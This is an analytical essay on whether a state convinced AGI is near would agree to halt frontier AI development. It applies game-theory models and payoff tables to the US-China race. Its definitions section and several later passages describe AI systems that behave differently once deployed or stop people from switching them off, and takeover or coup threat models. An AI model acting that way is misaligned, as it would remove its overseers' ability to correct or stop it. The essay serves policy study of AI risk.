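# Why the state most convinced of AGI may be least willing to limit its own frontier development

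## What a limit on frontier AI asks of the state that believes in AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and elsewhere are trying to build it, and some researchers and officials fear the consequences. One proposed remedy is a restraint agreement, in which two or more states accept limits on their own frontier development, meaning the training and research that advance the most capable AI systems. The United States and China matter most to such an agreement.

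An agreement to limit frontier AI would require a state that believes AGI is near to give up much more than one that doesn't. A government that thinks AGI is fifty years away, or impossible, gives up almost nothing by promising not to build it, and might sign for the goodwill alone. But a government that expects AGI in three years, and expects the first state that has it to dominate the rest, would be giving up the most valuable thing it has ever come close to owning. The agreement therefore depends on whether the believer will sign. The believer also has a reason to sign that the sceptic lacks, since only a state that thinks AGI is possible has reason to fear losing control of it.

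Definitions of AGI differ slightly. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, define it as a system that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to match the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, though the White House has used "super intelligence" much more loosely, for AI in general, since September 2026. The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters for a treaty. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, base their argument on superintelligence because they think it is the clearest case of a technology that would give its first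 owner a decisive military advantage. They note that with AGI, a state might gain more from spreading the technology through its economy than from having it first.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers intended. As Rendall and colleagues explain, designers may specify the wrong goal and get what they asked for instead of what they meant. Training may also reward the right behaviour without revealing why the system produces it, so a system that behaved well in training may then behave differently in use. Neither problem requires the system to be malicious. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Engineers can repair a misaligned system as long as they can switch it off, so the fear is of a system capable enough to prevent them from doing so.

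The leader is the state ahead in frontier AI, and the follower is the state behind it. The lead is the gap between them, usually measured in months. The winner's advantage is how much better it is to reach AGI first than second.

### Three beliefs that need not go together

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that governments convinced enough of AGI to take its dangers seriously would also see economic and military predominance at stake, and would race. The passage appears in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post that disputes his conclusion. Aschenbrenner may be right that these beliefs tend to go together, but an official can hold some without the others.

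How much a state gives up by accepting a limit depends first on how soon it expects AGI. Suppose two officials agree that AGI would settle the balance of power. The one who expects it in 2028 would see a five-year halt as stopping the whole contest, while the one who expects it in 2060 would see the same halt as a promise that gives up little. Expert opinion allows for both dates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, the estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though many researchers now expect AGI within a decade.

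Officials who agree on when AGI will arrive may still disagree about whether building it first brings a lasting advantage. Of two who expect it by 2029, one may think it will find a rival's missile submarines, while the other thinks spies will have copied it within the year. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would require a leap in military capability too abrupt for rivals to match or interrupt, and a way round their nuclear deterrent. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone will find a way round that deterrent. He argues that decoys, dispersal and the impossibility of a realistic test would defeat even an AGI-aided first strike, so a state with huge economic and conventional superiority still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed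 peer. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever the facts. A government that wrongly expects a decisive advantage will bargain just as it would if it were right.

A state's willingness to limit its own development also depends on whether its officials believe AGI may escape control. Two officials in Washington might both expect AGI by 2029 and a lasting military edge for whoever builds it first. One expects engineers to find and fix the faults in these systems as they do with aircraft, so she sees each month of a halt as a month of lead lost. The other puts the chance of losing control at one in five, and he fears that keeping the lead would make his own country the first to build a machine that nobody can stop. They could disagree this way after reading identical intelligence briefings, and the evidence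 does not force either to change their mind. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, while the majority did not.

An AGI-convinced state is one whose decision-makers act as if AGI is near and would bring great power. Either official could be running it.

Katzke and Futerman think that the first official's position is unstable. They grant the premise of the case for racing, that AGI would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that it makes loss of control both more dangerous and more likely. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of a great power could also overwhelm those of its maker if it escaped control. Such an advantage would also require a very fast jump in capability, leaving less time to discover whether the old methods of control still work. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.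 Their point about severity is hard to dispute, but their point about likelihood is weaker because it depends on the fast jump. They allow in a footnote that a leader could instead pull away through slow, sustained gains, though they think this less likely.

A government that fears losing control of superintelligence may still build it. In one hypothetical case, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers a Chinese victory no better than human extinction. A government that puts its own survival first will go ahead, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. This choice depends heavily on equating defeat with extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton did not equate them. Faced with the possibility that the first atomic test would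 burn off the atmosphere, he said he would sooner accept slavery under the Nazis than run that risk. The choice also depends heavily on the 20 percent estimate. An agreement that cut the chance of Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent would make holding back the smaller risk, even if American officials were no more afraid of losing control.

### Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Game theorists sort conflicts like this one by how each side ranks the possible outcomes. Here, each state can either halt or race. In a joint halt, neither wins the prize while the halt lasts. In the tables below, each cell gives the outcome's value to the United States, then to China. Values run from 3 for a state's best outcome to 0 for its worst, which is always halting while the other races.

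In a deadlock, a state prefers racing even to a joint halt that both sides would keep:

| Deadlock | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers come from Stanford's *Other Dilemmas*, a teaching page that uses the example of two countries that do not want to disarm. Neither country has cheated, and there is no bargain to rescue. Both states in the table prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but one such state is enough to prevent a deal that benefits both. Oye (1985) makes this point in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a standard account of why states do or do not cooperate. Inspectors and penalties do not solve the problem unless the penalties are large enough to change what the unwilling state wants.

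Swap the 1 and the 2 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states would now rather halt together than race together, yet each still does better by racing whatever the other does. A promise to halt therefore won't hold unless breaking it would leave a state worse off. In ordinary rivalries, the threat of later retaliation can deter cheating, but Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event whose arrival ends the game. In the repeated version of their model, states in a prisoner's dilemma find cooperation easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided that careful development benefits them more in the meantime than hurried development. So the belief that AGI is near itself makes cooperation harder to sustain,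 regardless of how much officials value getting AGI first.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can trap a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit:

| Stag hunt | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state's best outcome is now the joint halt, so neither has a reason to cheat a partner it trusts. It will still race if it expects the other to. The two states need assurance, which verification can supply without changing anyone's payoffs. Katzke and Futerman, who call this game a trust dilemma and think it the right model of a race to superintelligence, give the joint halt a value of 10 and keep the other three values at 2, 1 and 0. The larger value matters when a state is unsure what its rival will do. With the values in the table, a state that maximises its expected payoff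 halts only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to halt. With a value of 10, it halts if it thinks the chance of the other halting is above one in nine.

Recent writing on AI mostly argues over which of the last two games applies. Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from speeding up outweighs the shared harm of a catastrophe, and a coordination game much like the stag hunt when it does not. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same division, and finds a stag hunt once the probability of catastrophe is high enough. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, which similarly argues that a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest under certain conditions. Whether those conditions hold today is a separate question.

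Deadlock, in which a state prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, deserves more attention than it gets, because a deal needs the leader's signature. The RAND model cannot produce it, because the model's cautious option is slower and safer development, and one of the two countries still gets AGI. Two cautious countries each expect the average of the first and second prizes, while two hasty ones expect that average minus the expected harm from catastrophe. Joint caution is therefore always better than joint haste in the model, since both countries keep their chance at the first prize. Under a joint halt, the leader would have to give up that chance.

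The forum post does model a real halt, and gives it a value of zero. The post assumes that each side is equally likely to win and that losing is as bad as winning is good, so a race is also worth zero on average before counting the risk of catastrophe. Any such risk makes the joint halt better than the race for both sides. Suppose instead that the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, with a win worth 10 and a loss worth −10. The race is then worth 6 to the leader (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) and −6 to the follower, which would welcome a joint halt. The leader is in deadlock unless its fear of catastrophe outweighs those 6 points. The post mentions this case in a footnote and says that nothing much interesting happens there. That is fair for the post's question of whether a state would cheat on a halt, but a leader in this position would never agree to the halt in the first place.

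Wagner gave a similar warning earlier in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), arguing that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Oye drew on him for a working rule that, when states are in conflict, analysts should suspect a deadlock before asking why the states missed a bargain.

### Which state is the believer?

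Most writers on the subject describe the United States as both ahead in AI and more convinced of AGI than China. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and its allies are uniquely placed to develop superintelligence, and treat China as a possible competitor. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The heads of American AI companies predict AGI within a few years and warn of the consequences if China gets it first. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying in September 2026 that the country is ahead of China and that whoever wins AI wins. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most influential Chinese policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that the government's plans were about putting AI to use across the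 economy.

The same article also gives reason to doubt this picture. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke judged the Trump administration more sceptical of AGI than the Biden administration had been, and more concerned with keeping American AI technology dominant worldwide. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies, which invoke China to justify it. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A government that expected AGI to decide within a few years which country dominates would probably not let its rival buy the chips to build it.

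A government can want better AI than its rival, and refuse limits, for ordinary commercial and military reasons without expecting AGI. Evidence of danger might not change its position, at least until it took AGI seriously. For a state that already takes AGI seriously, the belief that winning would bring a lasting advantage is a reason to race, while the belief that AGI may escape control is a reason for a joint halt. Whether it accepts a limit depends on how strong its fear of losing control is compared with its confidence of winning.

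## Why believing in AGI makes stopping look expensive

A state that refuses limits because it wants to win the race to AGI is relying on several claims, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists before arguing against them. The first claims are that AGI is possible soon and that it could do most of the work people do, including research. A country that controlled it would therefore pull ahead in wealth and technology, and then in arms, until it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other state. The remaining claims are that a rival with that advantage would be a grave threat, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

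The usual explanation for why a delay of a few months would matter so much is that AI systems would take over AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, they point out, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A state that reached this stage six months before its rival would be five years ahead, at today's pace, by the time the rival got there. Without the speed-up, its lead would amount to only six months of progress, and a short halt would sacrifice much less.

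Aschenbrenner expected governments convinced of AGI to race for it. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he also argued that any treaty between them would be unstable because breakout would be too easy. Breakout means abandoning an agreement and reaching the forbidden capability before the other side can respond. For example, two states might halt just short of the point where AI can do AI research. If one secretly restarts and AI makes its research ten times faster, it will be two and a half years ahead at the normal pace by the time inspectors notice three months later. Both governments can work this out, so even one that would like to keep the treaty has a reason to break it first.

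Hendrycks and colleagues are just as doubtful about a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt, and without verification each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because it would need enormous new data centres that satellites can see. This argument is strong for a state that has yet to build them, but weaker for Aschenbrenner's breakout, which could begin in existing data centres, where satellites cannot see what the chips are computing. A treaty would then depend on the other methods Katzke and Futerman list, such as whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls on the chips themselves.

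### Prize, danger and speed in the RAND model

Abraham and colleagues model the believer's choice as a game between two countries. Each chooses simultaneously between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the added risk of catastrophe, which includes misuse and war between great powers as well as loss of control.

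Against a cautious rival, a country does better by accelerating when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the winner's advantage. As an illustration, take A as 100, B as 20, x as 0.3 and c as 10. Accelerating then adds 0.2 × 80 = 16 to what a country can expect, and costs it 10. The full payoffs, with the United States first in each cell, are:

| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
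|---|---|---|
| **US: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **US: accelerated** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Both countries accelerate and get 50 each, though they would have got 60 each if both had been cautious. An American official who thinks coming second would be nearly as good as coming first might instead put B at 90. She would gain only 0.2 × 10 = 2 by accelerating, so a danger of 10 is more than enough to keep her cautious as long as China is. The danger would have to exceed 16 to stop the believer, so the two officials may choose differently even if they agree completely about how large it is.

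Once the rival accelerates, c no longer affects the choice. The country faces that harm whatever it does, so it may as well try to win, even if c is 1,000. This result assumes that a second racer adds no further danger, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. With these numbers, a country whose rival is racing should stay cautious if joining the race would add more than 16 to the harm.

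Beliefs about timing come into the repeated version of the model, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and the countries profit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Call p the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C what a country earns in that round if both are cautious, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country has to pick one strategy and keep to it, mutual caution is stable when

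((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The fraction at the front is 1/9 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 9 if it has a 90 percent chance. With the illustrative numbers, caution must yield about 0.7 more per round than acceleration to be stable at 10 percent, and 54 more at 90 percent. So for a state drawn mainly by the prize, expecting AGI soon makes caution much harder to sustain. But if c is raised to 20, the bracket becomes negative, and at 90 percent caution is stable even if acceleration would yield up to 36 more per round. Expecting AGI soon strengthens either the pull of the prize or the fear of catastrophe, whichever is already greater.

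Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are alike and see the same prize and danger. They do not work out what happens otherwise, but we can do so from their payoffs. Suppose Washington puts B at 20, Beijing puts it at 90, and both put c at 10. Beijing would stay cautious if Washington did, but Washington accelerates anyway. Beijing then bears the danger in any case, so it accelerates too. In this model, one believer is enough to start a race. Fear in only one capital cannot prevent a race either. If both governments put B at 20, but Washington puts c at 20 and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing accelerates and Washington follows.

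Unequal chances of winning also change the result. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of being first if both are cautious, and 90 percent if it alone accelerates. Accelerating gains it 0.1 × 80 = 8, which is less than the danger of 10. If the follower could raise its own chance from 20 percent to 40 by accelerating alone, it would gain 16, so it would break a promise of caution while the leader would not. This example covers only the choice of speed, and a leader with little to gain from accelerating could still be in deadlock over a joint halt.

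### How much danger a believer will accept

If c is large enough, a state won't accelerate against a cautious rival, so much depends on how officials weigh catastrophe against defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to weigh defeat heavily. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. If several powers did so, each would be risking everyone's survival. Two independent 10 percent risks would give a 19 percent chance of at least one disaster.

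A slogan is weak evidence of what officials would approve. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast it with the limit set by Arthur Compton, who they say would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of catastrophe from the first atomic test. They place his decision after Germany's defeat, when there was no Nazi bomb left to fear, so his caution is consistent with the view that rivalry makes people reckless. But his remark about preferring Nazi slavery suggests that at least one man close to such a decision did not think defeat was the worst outcome.

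A believer who does fear losing control may still doubt that stopping would help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument that slowing AI might also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and such systems could eventually do some of the research themselves. Aschenbrenner's plan was to stay ahead and use part of the lead to work on safety.

They reply that haste leaves less time for safety work at every stage. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety work also consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a state that will not stop if it is. Other dangers need political solutions. No advance in machine learning could by itself produce a deal between Washington and Beijing that removes the losing side's reason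 to start a war. This is a good case for slowing down but a weaker one for a complete halt, during which researchers would have no new systems to learn from.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is why a race to build it would be so dangerous. They argue that a race would make loss of control worse and more likely, and could also start a war and destroy democracy in the country that won.

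An American system able to defeat China's nuclear deterrent would put China at America's mercy, so China would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the system was ready. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to military force, though players risk much less than governments do. If China could steal the technology, the American lead would disappear, and if it could not, it would have more reason to attack.

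They reject three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war. If China did not realise what superintelligence would mean, it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to. The project would be too big to keep secret. China might hold back from war if it expected to win the race, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

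If the United States won the race to AGI, whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. That would make a coup far easier. The speed and secrecy a race requires would also leave the public and its representatives little chance to decide who should hold such power.

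The argument about loss of control would probably not persuade an official who expects AGI to bring dominance but trusts engineers to keep it under control. If she puts the risk at one in a million, even a thousandfold increase would raise her estimate only to one in a thousand.

The risk of war would be harder for her to dismiss, because it depends on what China believes. Even an American superintelligence that obeyed every order would not reassure Beijing. Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to think China would not attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop the project, and bombing a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research is hard to imagine. Yet they think a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Hendrycks and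 colleagues more confidently expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance, and think the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking it.

Katzke and Futerman's answer about a rival that does not see AGI coming also has a gap. They assume that states want security, so a state with no competitor has no reason to race. But a leader who wants dominance for its own sake has a strong reason to race while the rival is not competing. A leader could be in this position, since most influential Chinese advisers reportedly did not expect AGI soon in 2025.

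The warning about power at home applies even if the system can be controlled, since a perfectly obedient system would be the most useful one for a coup. But it may not trouble the people making the decision, because a president might see command of superintelligence as an advantage even if members of Congress see it as a threat. So a leader can accept most of *The Manhattan Trap* and still prefer to race if that leader wants superintelligence, trusts the engineers to control it, expects to command it and thinks China would not dare to attack.

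### Would winning be decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and question whether a narrow lead would bring dominance. They suggest that people who favour racing imagine a level of AI that defeats every level below it, including the one just before. Dominance might require a very large gap. If so, a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A delay of a few months would then rarely decide who dominates, unless AI research had sped up enough for a state to advance many levels in that time.

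They doubt that a leader could open such a gap and keep it. Military strength depends partly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced too slowly to make a sudden jump in factory output likely. Followers can also catch up more cheaply than leaders can advance, for instance by training their own systems on the outputs of the leader's, or they can steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level can withstand the best-equipped state spies, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 and thought it very unlikely that quick fixes could bring them to level four within months. A rival that could not catch up could still sabotage the leader's data centres.

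They acknowledge that none of this is conclusive, because AI may help companies defend themselves against theft, and AI that keeps finding better ways to train AI could quickly open a large gap. They answer that such an intelligence explosion would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. This is reasonable, but it will not persuade an official who already doubts that loss of control is a danger.

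They also express the argument in payoffs. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while its rival races. The dangers of racing lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, and doubts about decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for joint restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but with these values a state that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races. If they had lowered the payoff for racing alone only to 3.5, racing would have remained strictly dominant. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the further benefits they expect from cooperation, such as joint work on safety.

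They also argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to join by showing it that there is a race. The one-round RAND model leaves this out because its countries choose only once and at the same time. They did not think the United States and China were truly racing in 2025, when governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. If they were right, an American attempt to beat China might have prompted China to start racing.

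The decision to accelerate depends as much on the size of the prize as on the size of the danger. The illustrative RAND numbers can be adjusted to allow for the chance that winning brings no lasting advantage and leaves A and B equal. A believer facing a cautious rival would then accelerate only if she put the chance of a decisive advantage above 62.5 percent, since 0.2 × 80 × 0.625 = 10. Concerns about theft, sabotage or the speed of robotics could bring her estimate below that figure without changing her view of the danger.

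## How likely catastrophe must be before a leader prefers a joint halt

Unlike RAND's model, the game in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* can show when a leader would agree to stop, if we let one side be more likely to win than the other. A philosophy teacher wrote the post with a good deal of help from AI models on the game theory, but the algebra is short enough to check by hand.

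Winning the race is worth V to a state if the winner keeps control of its AI, and losing is then worth −V. With probability p the winner loses control, and the catastrophe costs each state K. The leader wins a mutual race with probability q. A joint halt is worth zero to both. The leader can therefore expect:

- (1 − p)V − pK if it races alone
- (1 − p)(2q − 1)V − pK if both race
- −(1 − p)V − pK if only the follower races

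The term 2q − 1 is the leader's chance of winning minus its chance of losing, which is 0.6 for a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning.

If the follower races, the leader always does better by racing too, as in the RAND model. The danger term pK cancels out, leaving a gain of 2q(1 − p)V. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model. There, a player cannot reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by waiting, so the catastrophe's severity does not affect when a player deploys AGI. Fear of losing control can change the leader's choice only if the follower would also halt.

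The leader prefers a race even to a halt that both sides would keep, and so is in deadlock, as long as

p / (1 − p) < (2q − 1)V / K

The value of p at which this stops being true is the refusal threshold. The leader would still cheat on a halt as long as racing alone is worth more than zero, which is the case when

p < V / (V + K)

This limit is the cheating threshold. Between the two thresholds the leader faces a prisoner's dilemma, and above the cheating threshold it faces a stag hunt.

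Take V as 10 and K as 90, so that catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and give the leader an 80 percent chance of winning. The refusal threshold is then 6.25 percent and the cheating threshold is 10 percent. The leader's payoffs at three levels of danger are:

| Chance of losing control | Both halt | Only the leader races | Both race | Only the follower races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
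| 5% | 0 | 5.0 | 1.2 | −14.0 |
| 8% | 0 | 2.0 | −1.7 | −16.4 |
| 15% | 0 | −5.0 | −8.4 | −22.0 |

At a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader refuses a joint halt because the race is worth 1.2 to it and the halt is worth 0. The follower would sign, since it expects −10.2 from the race. At 8 percent, the leader also wants the halt, but it would gain 2 by cheating, so the deal needs penalties or inspections that make cheating unprofitable. At 15 percent, the leader would not build the technology even if it had no rivals. Katja Grace makes this last point without payoffs in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer.

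In a stag hunt, the leader needs only assurance that the follower will halt too, but it may have to be very sure. With the numbers above, a leader that puts the danger at 11 percent should halt only if it is at least 93 percent sure that the follower will. That requirement falls to 73 percent if the leader puts the danger at 15 percent, and to 56 percent if it puts the danger at 20 percent. Inspectors would therefore matter almost as much to a leader just above the cheating threshold as to one just below it.

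### Confidence of winning

The leader's odds have a large effect on whether it refuses a halt and no effect on whether it would cheat on one:

| Leader's chance of winning | Refuses below (K = 9V) | Would cheat below (K = 9V) | Refuses below (K = 4.5V) | Would cheat below (K = 4.5V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | never refuses | 10% | never refuses | 18.2% |
| 80% | 6.25% | 10% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
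| 95% | 9.1% | 10% | 16.7% | 18.2% |

If the leader has even odds of winning, any danger of catastrophe makes the race worse than the halt. If its chance of winning is 95 percent, it refuses to halt until the danger reaches 9.1 percent, and it wants an enforceable deal only when the danger is between 9.1 and 10 percent. A leader certain of victory would have no such range, because it could gain just as much by racing openly as by cheating. The cheating threshold stays at 10 percent whatever the odds of winning, because a state whose rival has halted has no one to race against. A footnote in the post makes the same point about the odds of winning and about how bad it would be to lose.

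If a follower narrows the gap, the leader may become willing to halt without becoming any more afraid of AI, because its chance of winning has fallen. A leader that puts the danger at 5 percent and K at 9V refuses a halt if its chance of winning is above about 74 percent and accepts one if its chance is lower. Overconfidence makes a halt less likely. Suppose Washington puts its chance of winning at 80 percent and Beijing puts its own at 60 percent. They can't both be right, but if each puts the danger at 2 percent, both will refuse a halt, since even Beijing refuses when it puts the danger below 2.2 percent.

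Better safety research can also make a leader refuse a joint halt. If researchers cut the risk of catastrophe from 8 percent to 4, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning no longer wants a halt it would have accepted before. The world then faces a 4 percent risk that a reliable agreement would have avoided. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, another forum post, warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors will take larger gambles than humanity should. This is a weak argument against safety research, since the agreement might never have come about and a race at 4 percent is much better than a race at 8. But reassuring a leader about control does not always help bring it into an agreement.

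### How bad is catastrophe compared with victory?

Doubling the prize, so that V is 20 while K stays at 90, raises both thresholds. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning now refuses a joint halt until the danger reaches 11.8 percent, and would cheat on one until it reaches 18.2 percent. This matters for a government only beginning to take AGI seriously, because its estimate of the prize may rise along with its estimate of the danger. An official who first put the danger at 5 percent and then doubled both estimates would still refuse, because 10 percent is below the new 11.8 percent threshold.

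The ratio of K to V also explains much of the disagreement over how large the danger must be. The post quotes Hunter Ash, an opponent of the AI safety movement, who claims that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. In this game, that is true only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the cheating threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The post cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, neither of whom leads a state, as putting the danger at 10 percent or more, which meets both thresholds.

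A much smaller ratio of K to V is also defensible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could help enforce AI agreements, suggests that states value winning at most about 1.5 times as much as cooperation. If cooperation is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, winning adds 0.5 and catastrophe takes away 1. K is then only twice V, and a state would cheat until the risk of catastrophe reached 33 percent. The same paper estimates that winning would be worth 2 to 10 times as much as cooperation if states valued each additional unit of territory and other resources equally, which would put the threshold between 50 and 90 percent.

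None of these ratios comes from observing what governments want. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two AI powers, uses similar values for survival and strategic control, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides them. The thresholds are best used to work out what an official's own beliefs imply. For example, an official who rejects a joint halt when the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent must either think the catastrophe is less than four times as bad as victory is good, or reject another part of the game, such as the assumption that a halt has no downside.

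### "We are more careful than they are"

People who favour racing often say that if we don't build it, they will, and that it would be worse if they did. One version of this argument is that the leader's engineers are more careful than the follower's. To test it, give each side its own chance of losing control if it wins. Keep V at 10, K at 90 and the leader's chance of winning at 80 percent, and suppose that the leader's own risk is 5 percent. The leader's payoffs then depend on the follower's risk as follows:

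| Follower's chance of losing control | Both halt | Both race | Only the follower races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1.2 | −14.0 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.2 | −26.0 |

A reckless follower makes stopping alone much worse for the leader. It also makes racing worse, because the leader has a one-in-five chance of losing to a state that may well destroy them both. Under a joint halt, the follower does not build the system. With these numbers, the leader prefers a joint halt only when it estimates the follower's risk of causing a catastrophe at more than 12.5 percent.

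The leader's confidence in its own engineers does count against a joint halt. If it put its own risk at 2 percent instead of 5, the race would be worth 1.2 again even with the follower's risk at 20 percent, and it would refuse the halt. But this depends on the leader's own risk being low, which being safer than its rival doesn't guarantee. A leader that put its own risk at 15 percent and its rival's at 40 would still do better if neither built the system.

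Fear of a foreign victory has a similar effect. So far, the game has treated losing as being as bad as winning is good. If losing to China were twice as bad, at −20, the refusal threshold for a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would fall from 6.25 percent to about 4.3 percent. If losing were four times as bad, the race would be worth nothing even before counting the danger of AI, and the leader would never refuse a halt that they expected both sides to keep. Dread of a Chinese victory should therefore make an official more willing to accept a joint halt, even though it also makes them less willing to stop alone.

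The recklessness argument still applies to an agreement that the follower might break. In the lower row of the table, the leader prefers a halt to the race only if the chance of the follower secretly building the system anyway is below about 4.6 percent (1.2 divided by 26). So the leader has good reason to demand stricter inspections of a reckless rival, but it would have no reason to refuse a halt if it could get them.

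### What a halt costs

A joint halt is worth zero in this game because nobody wins or loses. In practice, it would delay new medicines and economic growth. If that delay lowers each side's payoff by 2, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning refuses a halt until the danger reaches 8.3 percent instead of 6.25, and would cheat on one until the danger reaches 12 percent instead of 10. At even odds, where neither side refused before, both would now refuse if the danger were below 2.2 percent.

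*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a deadlock of this kind in which neither player is favoured to win. Each player earns 2 per round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 if both develop it safely. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The safe players do better if the accumulated risk is above about 13 percent, although unsafe play remains tempting in every round.

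A government would also lose less by slowing down than by stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both companies earn more if both advance, until a disaster ends their profits. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of safety research. Pacing means, roughly, that equally capable companies advance only as fast as safety research does.

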